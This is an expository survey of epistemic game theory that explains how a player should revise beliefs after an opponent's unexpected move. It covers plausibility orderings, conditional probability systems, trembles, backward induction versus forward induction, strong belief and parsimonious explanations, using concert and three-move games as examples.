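A conditional probability system represents the same kind of policy with numbers. It is a family of probability distributions, with one distribution P(· | E) for each event E that the agent might learn. Each distribution gives its own event probability 1, so P(E | E) = 1, and a chain rule links them. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then

P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C).

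If P(B | C) is positive, dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule. If it is zero, as it is for Ann's entry, neither the chain rule nor Bayes' rule determines p, Bob's probability for w3 after her entry. However, p is now part of the description of Bob from the beginning.

The chain rule does constrain how he updates his beliefs after that. Suppose that after Ann's entry he gives probability 0.3 to the slip in w2, 0.1 to the miscalculation in w4 and 0.6 to w3. If he then learns that she is heading for Mozart, he must give the slip probability 0.3/0.4 = 3/4.

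Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, describes how to turn one representation into the other. Given a system with a distribution for every non-empty set of worlds, rank one world at least as high as another if it has positive probability once the agent has narrowed things down to those two. In the other direction, an ordering usually fits many different systems. In the concert game, where Bob should choose Chopin only if p is above 3/4, some of the information lost matters:

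| Probability of w3 after Ann enters | Matching order | Better concert for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | w1, then w2, then w3 | Mozart |
| Above 0 but below 3/4 | w1, then w2 and w3 tied | Mozart |
| Exactly 3/4 | w1, then w2 and w3 tied | Either |
| Above 3/4 but below 1 | w1, then w2 and w3 tied | Chopin |
| 1 | w1, then w3, then w2 | Chopin |

A plausibility ordering treats a belief as certain until new information overturns it. It can show whether Bob has made up his mind, but if he hasn't, the ordering is the same whether he thinks a slip is barely possible or very likely. To decide what an undecided Bob should do, we need the probabilities.

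Bonanno nevertheless prefers orderings because they are simpler. A system that covers every event needs 7 distributions for three worlds and 1,023 for ten, although a player usually has only a few things to learn. This objection is weaker against the systems game theorists often use, which cover only what the players can observe. Bob's system would have just two distributions, one for the start and one for after Ann enters.

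### Which beliefs after a deviation are consistent

In equilibrium analysis, each player's strategy must be optimal given what the player believes at each point, including points that nobody expected to reach. If those beliefs were unrestricted, a player could justify almost any response to a deviation by believing something far-fetched about it. Bonanno uses a plausibility order to restrict these beliefs.

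The order ranks histories, or sequences of moves so far, instead of worlds. Adding a move to a history can never make it more plausible. At every point, at least one move must leave the history exactly as plausible as it was, and the same moves must do so at all the points that the player who is moving cannot tell apart. The players' strategies and beliefs are AGM-consistent if a single order satisfies two conditions:

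- The strategies give positive probability to exactly the moves that keep a history as plausible as before.
- A player who has to move gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories among those that fit what the player has observed.

In Bonanno's three-player example, Player 1 can end the game with c or continue with a or b. After b, Player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then chooses f or g, knowing only that Player 1 did not end the game. Everyone expects Player 1 to choose c, and expects that Player 2 would choose d after b.

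Suppose Player 3 plans to choose f. That is the better choice only if the moves so far were b and then e, so Player 3 must give that history some probability. But "b, e" takes two unexpected moves, while "b, d" takes only one because d is expected. This makes "b, d" as plausible as b alone and "b, e" less plausible, so "b, e" cannot be among the most plausible histories, and the belief that supports f is inconsistent. If Player 3 would choose g instead, Player 1 can do better than ending the game, because Player 1 gets 2 from a followed by g and only 1 from c.

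Subgame perfection does not rule out this problem. Player 3 can't tell which branch play has followed, so no part of the tree after the first move counts as a separate subgame. Bonanno's condition does rule it out, because under it Player 3 cannot assume a second deviation when one is enough to explain what happened. The condition does not determine whether Player 3 should find a or b the more plausible first deviation.

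In the concert game, the condition requires Bob's belief about which concert Ann chooses after entering to match her strategy. If her strategy is to stay out but choose Mozart if she enters, he must expect Mozart. He can expect Chopin if her strategy is to stay out but choose Chopin if she enters. This combination is also AGM-consistent, but it isn't an equilibrium because Bob would then go to Chopin and Ann would do better to enter. Bonanno defines a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as an AGM-consistent combination in which every choice is optimal and beliefs follow Bayes' rule among equally plausible histories. Both subgame perfect equilibria described earlier, one where Ann enters for Chopin and one where she stays out, meet these requirements.

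An order of histories therefore can't describe a Bob who initially thinks Ann would choose Mozart if she were in, but concludes from her entry that she will choose Chopin. It doesn't distinguish what he initially thinks she would do if she were in from what he would think she'd do if she entered. The three-world model can distinguish them because each world includes Ann's plan as well as her moves.

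David Kreps and Robert Wilson had earlier proposed a stricter condition, in which beliefs are the limits reached as the probabilities of unexpected moves shrink to zero. This condition implies that histories can be numbered by implausibility so that a given deviation adds the same amount at all the points that the player making it cannot tell apart. Bonanno's condition uses only the plausibility order, so it allows some odd combinations of judgments. For example, a player may find two deviations equally surprising after one pair of equally plausible openings, but find one of them more surprising after another such pair.

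Bonanno also assumes that a single order accounts for the beliefs of all the players, and calls this a common prior. Under this assumption, Ann and Bob agree in advance on what her entry would mean. But whether Ann should enter depends on how Bob would interpret her entry, which she may not know.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To describe Ann's uncertainty, the model needs worlds in which Bob has different plausibility orderings. Suppose he has the slip-first order in some worlds and the choice-first order in others, but in all of them he believes that Ann will stay out. Ann could then know everything he believes at the start and still not know which concert he would choose if she entered.

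Write B_Bob(φ | E) for "Bob believes φ conditional on E". If Ann finds the worlds with a slip-first Bob most plausible, then

B_Ann( B_Bob(Ann will choose Mozart | Ann enters) ),

and she stays out. If she finds the worlds with a choice-first Bob most plausible, she believes that he would expect Chopin, and she enters.

The order of w1, w2 and w3 also reflects what Bob thinks Ann believes. Her plan makes sense in w1 and w2 because she expects him to choose Mozart, and in w3 because she thinks he will probably choose Chopin. So when a choice-first Bob sees her enter, he changes his mind about both her plan and what she expects him to do. A slip-first Bob keeps both beliefs and only stops believing that she did what she planned.

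This works only if an agent's plausibility ordering can vary from world to world. Belardinelli and Zhang use a simplified version in which each agent has one fixed ordering of all the worlds. The agent's beliefs are then the same in every world, so nobody can be wrong about them.

The AGM postulates give little guidance here because, as Camargo explains, the original theory covers only beliefs about the outside world, not beliefs about anyone's beliefs. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, Thielscher and Son (2026) extend the postulates to several agents, but the extended postulates still constrain only what each agent believes about the facts. They think rules for beliefs about beliefs would be harder to justify.

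Thielscher and Son apply a version of full-meet revision to a group of agents. This policy satisfies all of the extended AGM postulates, but it can change an agent's beliefs for no reason. Suppose two colleagues both believe that a door is locked, and one of them learns that it is open. The other then stops believing that the door is locked and comes to believe, falsely, that the first does not think it is open. Thielscher and Son then construct policies that leave the other agents' beliefs about the facts unchanged, and one of these also satisfies their postulates for successive revisions. They point out that a plausibility model would already contain each agent's policy for revising its beliefs, while the agents in their models start without one.

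### What plausibility models cannot represent

In a plausibility model, Ann can be wrong about Bob, about the game and about what she herself will do. But if she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Belardinelli and Zhang think this excludes real cases. They describe an employer who professes a belief in gender equality but keeps favouring one gender when hiring. Perhaps the employer believes that candidates of that gender are better qualified but is wrong about whether they have this belief.

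This matters when an observer asks an agent to explain a deviation. The employer might sincerely call the latest hiring decision a slip, even though it followed from the same belief as all the others. In a plausibility model, though, an agent that denies a belief it holds can't be sincere.

Belardinelli and Zhang's other objection concerns giving up a belief without adopting a new one. In their example, the woman who is sure she locked her office hears only that the door might be open. She should stop believing that it is locked without starting to believe that it is open. A plausibility model can easily represent this state of mind as a tie between the two worlds, but it is hard to reach that tie from a model in which "locked" ranks above "open".

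In the standard method, the news comes with its own plausibility order, which takes priority over the old one. If the new order ranks one of the two worlds higher, that world becomes the more plausible. If it ranks them equally, the old ranking stays. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that splitting each world into several copies does not get around this, because it would take an endless series of ever more plausible copies, and the definition of a plausibility ordering requires every set to have a most plausible member.

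Bob can run into the same problem. Suppose Ann has entered and Bob believes she slipped. A friend then remarks that she might have meant to enter. Bob should become undecided, but under the standard method he either keeps believing she slipped or becomes convinced she meant to enter.

Belardinelli and Zhang solve the problem by giving up the ranking and returning to plain lists of possible worlds. When an agent hears that one of its beliefs might be false, it adds all the worlds in which that belief is false to its list. If Bob hears before the game that Ann might enter, he adds both w2 and w3. He is then open to both explanations, but he would also have to add every other world in which she enters, however far-fetched. The method also does not satisfy many of the AGM postulates.

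Numbering the worlds offers another solution. One revision rule that Camargo examines adds 1 to the number of every world where the news is false, then lowers all the numbers equally so that the lowest is 0 again. Suppose that after Ann's entry, Bob gives w2 the number 0 and w3 the number 1. If he applies this rule to his friend's remark, w2 moves up to 1, the two worlds are tied, and he is undecided. But this result depends on the size of the gap between the worlds, which an ordering doesn't record. If w3 had started at 2, he would still believe that she slipped.

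## Treating the deviation as a mistake: backward induction

The most influential argument for ranking a slip first comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. In 1975 he proposed analysing games as if, at each move, there were a small chance that the player's hand would "tremble" and they would take an action they did not plan. These slips are independent of one another, and players choose their best plans given this risk. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a combination of strategies that these plans approach as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero.

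Trembles remove the problem of dividing zero by zero, because every action now has some probability. Suppose Ann plans to stay out, and to choose Mozart if in, and each of her moves goes wrong with probability ε. The chance that she enters is ε, and the chance that she enters and then chooses Chopin is ε × ε. By Bayes' rule, Bob's probability for Chopin after she enters is

ε² / ε = ε.

If ε is 1 per cent, Bob is 99 per cent sure that she will choose Mozart. Because her entry has already happened, his prediction depends only on how likely she is to slip again, and Selten assumes that the first slip does not make a second more likely. If first slips were just as rare but four out of five led to a second, Bob's probability for Chopin would be 4/5, and he should choose Chopin too.

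Selten's theory leaves open which slips are more likely. In 1978 the economist Roger Myerson proposed that slips are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. In his proper equilibrium, a strategy that would earn a player less than another has at most ε times the other's probability, and ε again shrinks to zero. If Bob will almost certainly go to Mozart, Ann gets 2 from staying out, about 1 from entering for Mozart and about 0 from entering for Chopin. With ε at 1 per cent, entering for Chopin is at most a hundredth as likely as entering for Mozart, so if Ann enters, Bob should again expect Mozart. Here the conclusion follows from how much each error lowers Ann's payoff, so Bob does not have to assume that one slip is no evidence of another.

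Whether serious slips are rarer than minor ones depends on what causes them. People usually take more care when more is at stake, which supports Myerson's rule. But if someone has swapped the labels on Ann's buttons, she will make a serious error as readily as a minor one. Myerson's rule also does not eliminate either of the two equilibria of the concert game. If Bob will almost certainly go to Chopin, entering for Chopin is Ann's best strategy rather than a slip.

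### A game with three moves

The concert game ends soon after Ann's surprise. A game in which she moves again after Bob has responded is a better test of how much he should learn from it. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use one of this kind. With 1 added to each of Bob's payoffs, which changes none of his choices, it looks like this:

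| Who moves | Payoffs if they stop (Ann, Bob) | If they go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 1 | Bob moves |
| Bob | 1, 4 | Ann moves again |
| Ann | 4, 3 | The game ends with 3, 6 |

Backward induction starts with the last move, where Ann would stop because stopping gives her 4 and going on gives her 3. Bob, expecting this, would stop at his move to get 4 rather than 3. Ann, expecting that, stops at her first move to get 2 rather than 1. Ann ends up with 2 and Bob with 1, although they would get 4 and 3 if each went on once and Ann then stopped.

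Suppose Ann continues at her first move. To follow the backward induction solution, Bob has to treat this as an isolated event and expect her to stop next time.

### Expecting rational play from now on

Equilibrium concepts such as Selten's also require the players' beliefs about one another's strategies to be consistent. In Kreps and Wilson's closely related sequential equilibrium, each player believes that the others are right about what he believes. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) argues that this condition is hard to justify when people play a game only once and cannot talk beforehand. Three later accounts of backward induction do not require it.

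Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality*, starts with a player who always believes the others will choose rationally in the future, whatever they have done so far. Under common belief in future rationality, players also always believe that the others believe this about their own opponents, and so on. "Future" includes the present, because several players may move at once.

In the three-move game, Bob has to believe that Ann will stop at her last move, even after she has surprised him. He therefore stops, and because Ann expects him to reason this way, she stops at the start. Perea proved that a procedure called backward dominance finds exactly the strategies that players can rationally choose under this assumption, if they do not also have to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The procedure eliminates strictly dominated strategies, which are those for which some alternative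 does better whatever the others do.

Perea's assumption lets Bob explain Ann's first move as a slip, in some other way, or not at all, as long as he expects rational choices from now on. In *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, Becerril-Borja and Perea add a limited belief that the opponents' past choices were rational too. They prove that this stronger assumption still allows every properly rationalizable strategy. These are the strategies that remain reasonable if players treat worse errors as much less likely, as Myerson proposed, but the players need not be in equilibrium.

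In *Keep 'hoping' for rationality*, Baltag, Smets and Zvesper derive backward induction using plausibility models. They call a player dynamically rational if the choices still open to her are rational given what she now believes and knows. As Battigalli and De Vito explain, an earlier irrational move does not make her dynamically irrational. The meaning of "Ann is rational" therefore changes as the game goes on, so the claim can be false at her first move and true afterwards.

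Bob's belief in Ann's rationality is stable if he keeps it throughout the game. For example, he might rank "she stops at once" as most plausible, "she goes on once and then stops" next and "she goes on twice" last. When she goes on, he rules out the first possibility and still believes that her remaining choice will be rational. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper proved that dynamic rationality, together with common knowledge that everyone has a stable belief in it, leads to backward induction in games without ties that have perfect information, meaning that players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

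Battigalli and De Vito make the slip explicit. They assume that players plan optimally and believe in continuation consistency, which means each player expects the others to follow their plans from now on, whether or not they did so before. They also assume common full belief in both conditions. A full belief is one a player holds with certainty whatever happens in the game.

This is possible because both conditions concern how players think. No move by Ann could prove that she had planned badly, since she might have planned well and slipped. But rationality also requires her to do what she plans, so full belief in her rationality is impossible if she can make a move that no rational player would make.

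Their Theorem 1 covers finite games of perfect information in which nobody who chooses between two endings is indifferent between them. Under these assumptions, everyone has the backward induction plan and always expects the others to follow theirs from that point on. The proof works from the end of the game to the beginning, and in the three-move game it takes three steps:

1. Ann plans optimally, so she plans to stop at her last move.
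2. Bob is certain that she plans optimally, even after she has gone on once. He is therefore certain that she plans to stop at her last move. Because he believes in continuation consistency, he is also certain that she will do it, so he plans to stop.
3. Ann is certain that Bob reasons like this and will do what he plans, so she plans to stop at once.

If the players also do what they plan, Ann stops at once. If she doesn't, Bob concludes that she failed to carry out her plan, and he stops. Battigalli and De Vito write that a player who reasons like Bob may "stubbornly neglect the past".

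This result depends on the words "from now on". Suppose players believe at the start that the others will follow their plans, but may believe anything about this after a surprise. Battigalli and De Vito show that backward induction then doesn't follow, even if everyone remains certain that the others plan optimally. Bob can think that Ann plans to stop at her last move but will probably fail to. He can then go on, and Ann can go on at the start because she expects him to.

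When players move simultaneously, even the full set of assumptions may rule out few strategies. In the concert game, it rules out only "enter and choose Mozart" for Ann and nothing for Bob, who can still treat her entry as a mistake.

### How a mistake becomes profitable

Let r be the probability Bob gives, after Ann has gone on, to her going on again. Stopping is worth 4 to him. Going on is worth

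3(1 − r) + 6r = 3 + 3r,

which is more than 4 if r is above 1/3. Now let s be the probability Ann gives to Bob going on. If she goes on at the start and plans to stop at her next move, she can expect

1(1 − s) + 4s = 1 + 3s,

which is more than the 2 she gets by stopping if s is above 1/3.

So Bob should go on if Ann's apparent mistake leads him to put the probability of another one above 1/3. If Ann expects this response, she should make the "mistake" on purpose. She goes on, Bob goes on in case she errs again, and she then stops and collects 4. Bob gets 3, which is less than the 4 he could have had by stopping but more than the 1 he would have got if she had stopped at once.

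If Ann slipped once, she will stop at her next move. If she went on deliberately and is rational, she will also stop, because 4 is more than 3. Bob will therefore go on only if he thinks that Ann is prone to slips, plans badly or wants something other than these payoffs. The dispute about backward induction in this game is about whether one odd move is evidence of such a lasting trait.

If Ann's slips are independent and rare, the probability that she makes a second one is below 1/3, but if she has misunderstood the rules, the probability that she goes on again may be higher. Suppose Bob is initially 98 per cent sure that Ann will stop at once. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she is confused and will go on at every opportunity, and a 1 per cent chance that she is competent but will go on once by accident. After she goes on the first time, the two explanations are equally likely,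 so r is 1/2 and he should go on.

### The backward induction paradox

Asheim and Brunnschweiler trace the paradox to work by Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny in the 1980s. Applied to the three-move game, it runs as follows:

1. At the start, Ann and Bob are rational, and they have common belief in this. Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.
2. If so, Ann stops at once, as backward induction recommends.
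3. If she goes on instead, Bob learns that something he believed was false.
4. He may then believe, with a probability above 1/3, that she will go on again.
5. If he believes that, he should go on.
6. If Ann gives a probability above 1/3 to this response, she should go on at the start, which contradicts the second step.

The argument for stopping depends on how Bob would respond to a move that, according to the same argument, Ann will never make. The calculations above establish the fifth and sixth steps, so the dispute is about the other steps.

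Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. His result assumes what he calls substantive rationality, which means that players choose rationally at every point in the tree, including points they never reach. Bob knows that a rational Ann would stop at her last move if she got there, so the fourth step fails. But as Battigalli and De Vito note, Aumann's framework does not let players revise their beliefs about one another when they consider hypothetical moves. When Bob considers what to do if Ann goes on, he still knows that she is rational. The result therefore does not show that he would have to keep this belief if she actually surprised him.

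Stalnaker holds that Bob's policy for revising his beliefs is separate from his initial beliefs. If he is right, common belief in rationality at the start allows the fourth step but does not guarantee the second. Bob can learn something about Ann's next move from her first, even if the first doesn't cause the next. If she goes on because she has misread the payoffs, the misreading is a reason to expect her to go on again.

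Reny's criticism concerns the first step. Asheim and Brunnschweiler explain that Reny and Cristina Bicchieri linked the paradox to the impossibility of common knowledge of rationality in games like this one. If everyone knew throughout the game that everyone was rational, nobody could face a move that a rational player would not make. But Bob's strategy has to include a response to such a move. Even if players initially assign zero probability to irrational behaviour, the analysis has to allow for it.

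Battigalli and De Vito avoid Reny's problem by assuming only beliefs that no move can refute. Their assumptions rule out the fourth step, because a Bob who believes in continuation consistency is certain that Ann will stop next time. Their theorem shows that backward induction is coherent, but not that a reasonable Bob has to respond to surprises this way.

The paradox does not support going on either. If Bob realises that Ann might go on in order to exploit his doubts, her move is no longer good evidence that she is prone to mistakes. If she is rational and is exploiting him, she will stop at her next turn, so he should stop now. But if she expects him to work this out, she has no reason to go on, and a player who goes on anyway is probably confused after all.

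In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that cooperating can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds if one player might be committed to tit-for-tat, which means repeating the other player's previous move. The three-move game has a stable solution of the same kind. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Ann always goes on, and that otherwise she is rational and makes no slips.

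If a rational Ann never went on at the start, anyone who did would be the stubborn type and certain to go on again, so Bob would go on too, and a rational Ann would then want to go on at the start. If she always went on, Bob would see only a 1 per cent chance of her going on again, so he would stop and she would regret going on. In equilibrium she goes on about 2 per cent of the time. Counting the stubborn type, Bob then sees someone go on in 3 per cent of games. In a third of those games the player is stubborn, and in the other two thirds a rational Ann has deliberately made what looks like a mistake. These proportions leave Bob indifferent between stopping and going on. He goes on a third of the time, which leaves a rational Ann indifferent too.

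### Learning about one player and learning about others

Bob might use Ann's first move to predict what she will do later, and also to predict what other people will do. Asheim and Brunnschweiler separate these two inferences and suggest that the paradox requires only the first.

To test this, they give the last move to a third player, Carol, who gets the same payoffs as Ann. Backward induction gives the same answer as before. But if Ann goes on, Bob now has to predict Carol, who has not done anything unusual.

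They then apply what they call the Independent Dekel-Fudenberg Procedure, which eliminates strategies in rounds. Players must be rational and cautious, so they never completely rule out any strategy, even one to which they give probability zero. Their beliefs about different opponents must also be independent, so what Ann does cannot change Bob's beliefs about Carol. The procedure solves the three-player game in three rounds:

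1. Going on is never better for Carol than stopping, and it is worse if she actually gets to move. A cautious Carol therefore stops.
2. Bob expects Carol to stop, whatever Ann has done, so he stops.
3. Ann expects both of them to stop, so she stops at once.

In the two-player game, elimination ends after the first round, which rules out Ann planning to go on twice but leaves Bob's response open. Bob can start out certain that Ann will stop, yet give her an even chance of going on again if she unexpectedly goes on the first time. This satisfies the independence condition because he is revising his beliefs about Ann based on her own action. Both players can therefore go on.

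Asheim and Brunnschweiler prove that the procedure leads to backward induction in games of perfect information without ties if each player moves only once. If someone moves more than once, other outcomes can survive. They also show that the independence condition is necessary. Without it, Bob could treat Ann's move as evidence about Carol, and outcomes that backward induction excludes would survive even in the three-player game.

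This helps to explain how Selten's theory leads to backward induction when the same person moves repeatedly. The theory treats each of a player's moves as if a separate agent made it, with the same payoffs but independent trembles. Bob can therefore predict Ann's last move as if Carol were making it. This approach suits errors caused by momentary accidents, but not those caused by tiredness, a false belief about the rules or a faulty controller, which persist from one of Ann's moves to the next.

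Independence between people can fail too. If Ann and Carol learned the game from the same badly printed instructions, Ann's error is evidence that Carol may make one too. Asheim and Brunnschweiler acknowledge that many theorists now reject independence as a general requirement, because an observer's beliefs about two players can be connected even when the players choose separately. They knew of no experiment that compared the two versions of the game. Such an experiment would show whether people learn more from a deviation when the same player will move again.

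### Assuming no more deviations than necessary

Bob could assume as few slips as possible instead of estimating how likely they are. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) develops such a principle of parsimony. A set of unplanned actions explains an unexpected situation if those actions, together with otherwise planned behaviour, could have led to it. The explanation is parsimonious if removing any one action from the set would make it fail.

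When Ann enters in the concert game, her entry alone explains why Bob has to choose a concert, so he need not suppose that she has also departed from her plan to choose Mozart. In the three-move game, Ann's going on once explains why it is Bob's turn, so he expects her to stop next time. The principle gives the same answers as Selten's trembles without using small probabilities.

An explanation is parsimonious in this sense if it contains no unnecessary deviations, even if another explanation has fewer. Suppose a player's turn to move could have come about through one unplanned action by Ann, or through one each by Bob and Carol. Both explanations are parsimonious, because neither contains an unnecessary action. Milchtaich grants that the explanation involving two people may seem more strained, but the principle excludes only assumptions that are plainly unnecessary.

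Milchtaich proves that every belief based on vanishing trembles is an average of beliefs based on parsimonious explanations. Trembles can restrict which averages are possible, though. In one of Milchtaich's examples, four players all plan to choose R, and a fifth learns only that two of them chose L. Any of the six possible pairs is a parsimonious explanation. If p₁₂ is the probability that players 1 and 2 were responsible, and so on, independent trembles require

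p₁₂ × p₃₄ = p₁₃ × p₂₄ = p₁₄ × p₂₃.

Suppose the fifth player knows that players 1 and 2 are close friends, as are players 3 and 4, and suspects that one pair of friends acted together. If each pair has probability 1/2, the first product is 1/4 and the others are 0. Assuming independent trembles rules out this natural suspicion, because every deviation is then a separate accident.

A parsimonious explanation of the past also never implies that someone will deviate in the future. Beliefs based on trembles can lack this property, as Milchtaich shows with an example from Kreps and Garey Ramey. Players 1 and 3 both plan to quit, and chance decides which of them moves first. Player 2 moves between them without knowing the order, and only if the first player failed to quit. Player 2's equilibrium choice makes sense only if player 2 assigns each order a probability of at least 1/3. If player 2 forms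 this belief by supposing that both of the others tend to go on, then the one still to move may go on too, so player 2 can no longer assume that everyone will follow their plans from now on.

Often several explanations are parsimonious, and other equilibrium concepts let the theorist pick whichever one supports the desired answer. Milchtaich gives the example of a dollar hidden with equal probability in a blue or a yellow box. A seller knows which box holds it and offers to tell the buyer for a price. The buyer can pay, or refuse and open one box. The information is worth 50 cents because a guess finds the dollar only half the time.

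Yet there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the seller asks for only 20 cents. The buyer would refuse any other price and open the blue box, believing that an unexpected price means the dollar is there. The seller therefore has no reason to ask for 30 cents. But an unexpected price could equally be a sign that the dollar is in the yellow box, in which case the buyer would do much better to pay 30 cents. The same belief about unexpected prices can support an equilibrium at any price from 0 to 50 cents.

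In Milchtaich's alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, a player's choice must be optimal under every parsimonious explanation of how the situation arose. Sometimes no choice meets this standard, so Milchtaich also allows solutions that leave some responses unspecified. In the box game, the seller then always gets 50 cents. The buyer accepts that price and refuses anything higher, but the solution does not specify how the buyer would respond to a lower one.

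Milchtaich calls the parsimony principle "simple but crude" and discusses several of its limits. One is that an observer who applies it can infer a deviation where there is none. Suppose a player either draws a number between 0 and 1 at random or chooses one, and an observer sees only the number. Any particular number had probability zero of being drawn, so the observer concludes that the player chose it, even if the player left it to chance as planned. Milchtaich suspects that this is partly an artefact of the model, because nobody can read or transmit a number with unlimited precision.

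The principle also leaves out motives, since it depends only on the shape of the game tree and the players' strategies. In the Beer-Quiche game, a player who is either strong or weak orders breakfast, and an opponent who sees the order decides whether to fight. In one equilibrium, both types order beer, and the opponent would fight anyone who ordered quiche. If someone does, "a strong player deviated" and "a weak player deviated" are equally parsimonious. But a strong player would lose by ordering quiche however the opponent responded, while a weak player might gain. Once the opponent considers this, the only reasonable explanation is that a weak player deviated, so fighting is justified.

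A player's motives can also be a reason against the simplest explanation. Milchtaich suggests preferring explanations in which nobody uses a strictly dominated strategy. In the concert game, Ann always earns more by staying out than by entering and choosing Mozart. It would then be better to assume that she departs twice from the plan Bob had ascribed to her, by entering and by choosing Chopin, than that she departs only once.

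This criterion is convincing if Ann chose her actions as a single plan, but if she slipped, she never planned to enter for Mozart. A dominated combination of actions is therefore evidence against a slip only if Bob already assumes that people do what they plan.

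## Treating the deviation as a deliberate choice: forward induction

In forward induction, an agent assumes that an unexpected action was a deliberate choice for as long as the evidence allows. When Ann does something unexpected, Bob looks for a plan that would have made it worth doing, and he stops treating her as rational only if no such plan exists. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) formalized this reasoning as a condition on beliefs in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*.

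### Strong belief

An agent strongly believes a claim if it is certain of it at the start and remains certain for as long as what it has observed does not contradict it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare such a claim to a working hypothesis. If P(E | h) is Bob's probability for E after the sequence of moves h, he strongly believes E when

P(E | h) = 1 for every h that is compatible with E.

Unlike full belief, strong belief also works for a claim like "Ann is rational", which some moves would refute.

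In the concert game, Ann can rationally enter and go to Chopin if she expects Bob to be there, so her entry is consistent with her being rational. If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he must still be certain of it after she enters, and he concludes that she is going to Chopin.

Bob cannot protect all his beliefs in this way. Battigalli and Siniscalchi consider his beliefs that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose Mozart. Together these imply that she stays out, but each alone is compatible with her entering, since a rational Ann might expect Chopin and an Ann who expects Mozart might enter irrationally. If Bob strongly believed both, he would have to stay certain of both after she entered, which is impossible.

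Bob could instead strongly believe only the combined claim that Ann is rational and expects Mozart. Her entry contradicts that claim, and he can then believe anything about her, including that she will choose Mozart. So forward induction requires more than a general tendency to keep old beliefs. Bob has to give his belief in Ann's rationality priority over his belief about what she expects.

### Levels of sophistication and rounds of elimination

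Bob can also ask whether Ann's move makes sense for someone who thinks that he is rational, or for someone who thinks that he reasons about her in this way. Battigalli and Siniscalchi define degrees of strategic sophistication:

- A minimally sophisticated player is rational.
- A first-order sophisticated player is rational and strongly believes that the others are rational.
- A second-order sophisticated player is all of this, and also strongly believes that the others are first-order sophisticated.

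If a move shows that Ann is not first-order sophisticated, a second-order Bob still assumes that she is rational until something refutes that too. Under common strong belief in rationality, which includes every order, players explain each unexpected move by the highest degree of sophistication compatible with it.

Strong rationalizability finds the strategies that such players can choose by eliminating strategies in rounds. David Pearce introduced it in 1984 as extensive-form rationalizability, and *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) notes that standard textbooks still do not cover it. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal for some conditional probability system in which the player is certain, at each point in the game, that the others are using strategies that could have led to that point and that, among those, have survived the most rounds.

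*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* explains that a method by Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson gives the same result round by round, without mentioning beliefs. The method removes a strategy if, from some point the strategy can reach, an alternative does better against every strategy the others might still be using.

In the concert game, three rounds are enough:

| Round | New assumption | Strategies eliminated |
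|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both players are rational | Ann's "enter and choose Mozart", which earns at most 1 when staying out earns 2 |
| 2 | Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational | Bob's "choose Mozart", because the only surviving plan that includes entering ends at Chopin |
| 3 | Ann believes that Bob reasons as in round 2 | Both of Ann's plans to stay out, because entering for Chopin now earns her 3 |

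Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that the strategies left after the first round are exactly those that minimally sophisticated players can choose, that those left after the second are exactly those that first-order sophisticated players can choose, and so on. The proof requires a model that contains every belief the players could hold about each other.

If Bob believes that Ann reasons as in round 3, he expects her to enter, so her entry does not surprise him. In the original story, Bob was certain that she would stay out, so he can be at most second-order sophisticated. He goes to Chopin after she enters, but he had not expected her to foresee this.

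### The price of a rational explanation

Bob can explain Ann's entry without thinking badly of her. She expects him to choose Chopin, and he does. Perea's *Plausibility Orderings in Dynamic Games* uses a game in which a rational explanation costs more, and *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* explains the same game in words. Player 1 can choose b, which ends the game with 3 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, or a. After a, player 1 chooses c or d while player 2 chooses e, f or g. These payoffs, with player 1's first, fit the explanation:

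| | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| d | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Player 2 has no reason to choose g, because it earns 0 in both rows while e and f earn at least 1. If player 1 realises this, they will expect at most 2 from choosing a, so they will take the 3 instead. Both styles of reasoning predict b.

Suppose player 1 chooses a.

If that was a mistake, player 1 presumably still thinks player 2 will avoid g. Player 1 would then get 2 from c and only 1 from d, so player 2 should expect c and reply with e.

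If player 1 chose a deliberately, they must have planned to continue with d, because c never earns more than 2. Let x be the probability that player 1 assigns to g. Choosing a and then d has an expected value of 1 + 3x, which is more than 3 only if x is above 2/3. Player 2 should therefore expect d and reply with f.

If player 2 assigns probability y to d, e is worth 2 − y and f is worth 1 + y, so f is better when y is above 1/2.

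To keep believing that player 1 is rational, player 2 must suppose that player 1 was more than two-thirds sure that player 2 would make the foolish reply g. Player 1 could not plausibly have been counting on player 2 to play g by accident, since accidents are not that common. Player 2 must therefore accept either that player 1 slipped and failed to do as planned, or that player 1 chose deliberately and badly misjudged player 2.

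Under common strong belief in rationality, player 2 always favours the second explanation, because player 2 gives up the belief that player 1 thinks player 2 is rational before giving up the belief that player 1 is rational. That ranking is reasonable if player 1 is a newcomer who tends to underestimate other people, but much less reasonable if player 2 has just watched player 1 study the payoffs and remark that nobody would choose g.

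The elimination procedure shows how player 2 interprets a. The first round removes g and "a, then c". The second removes "a, then d", because player 1 now rules out g, and it also removes e. No remaining plan of player 1's includes a, so player 2 interprets a using the plans that survived the first round. Only one of those includes a, so player 2 takes a to be part of "a, then d".

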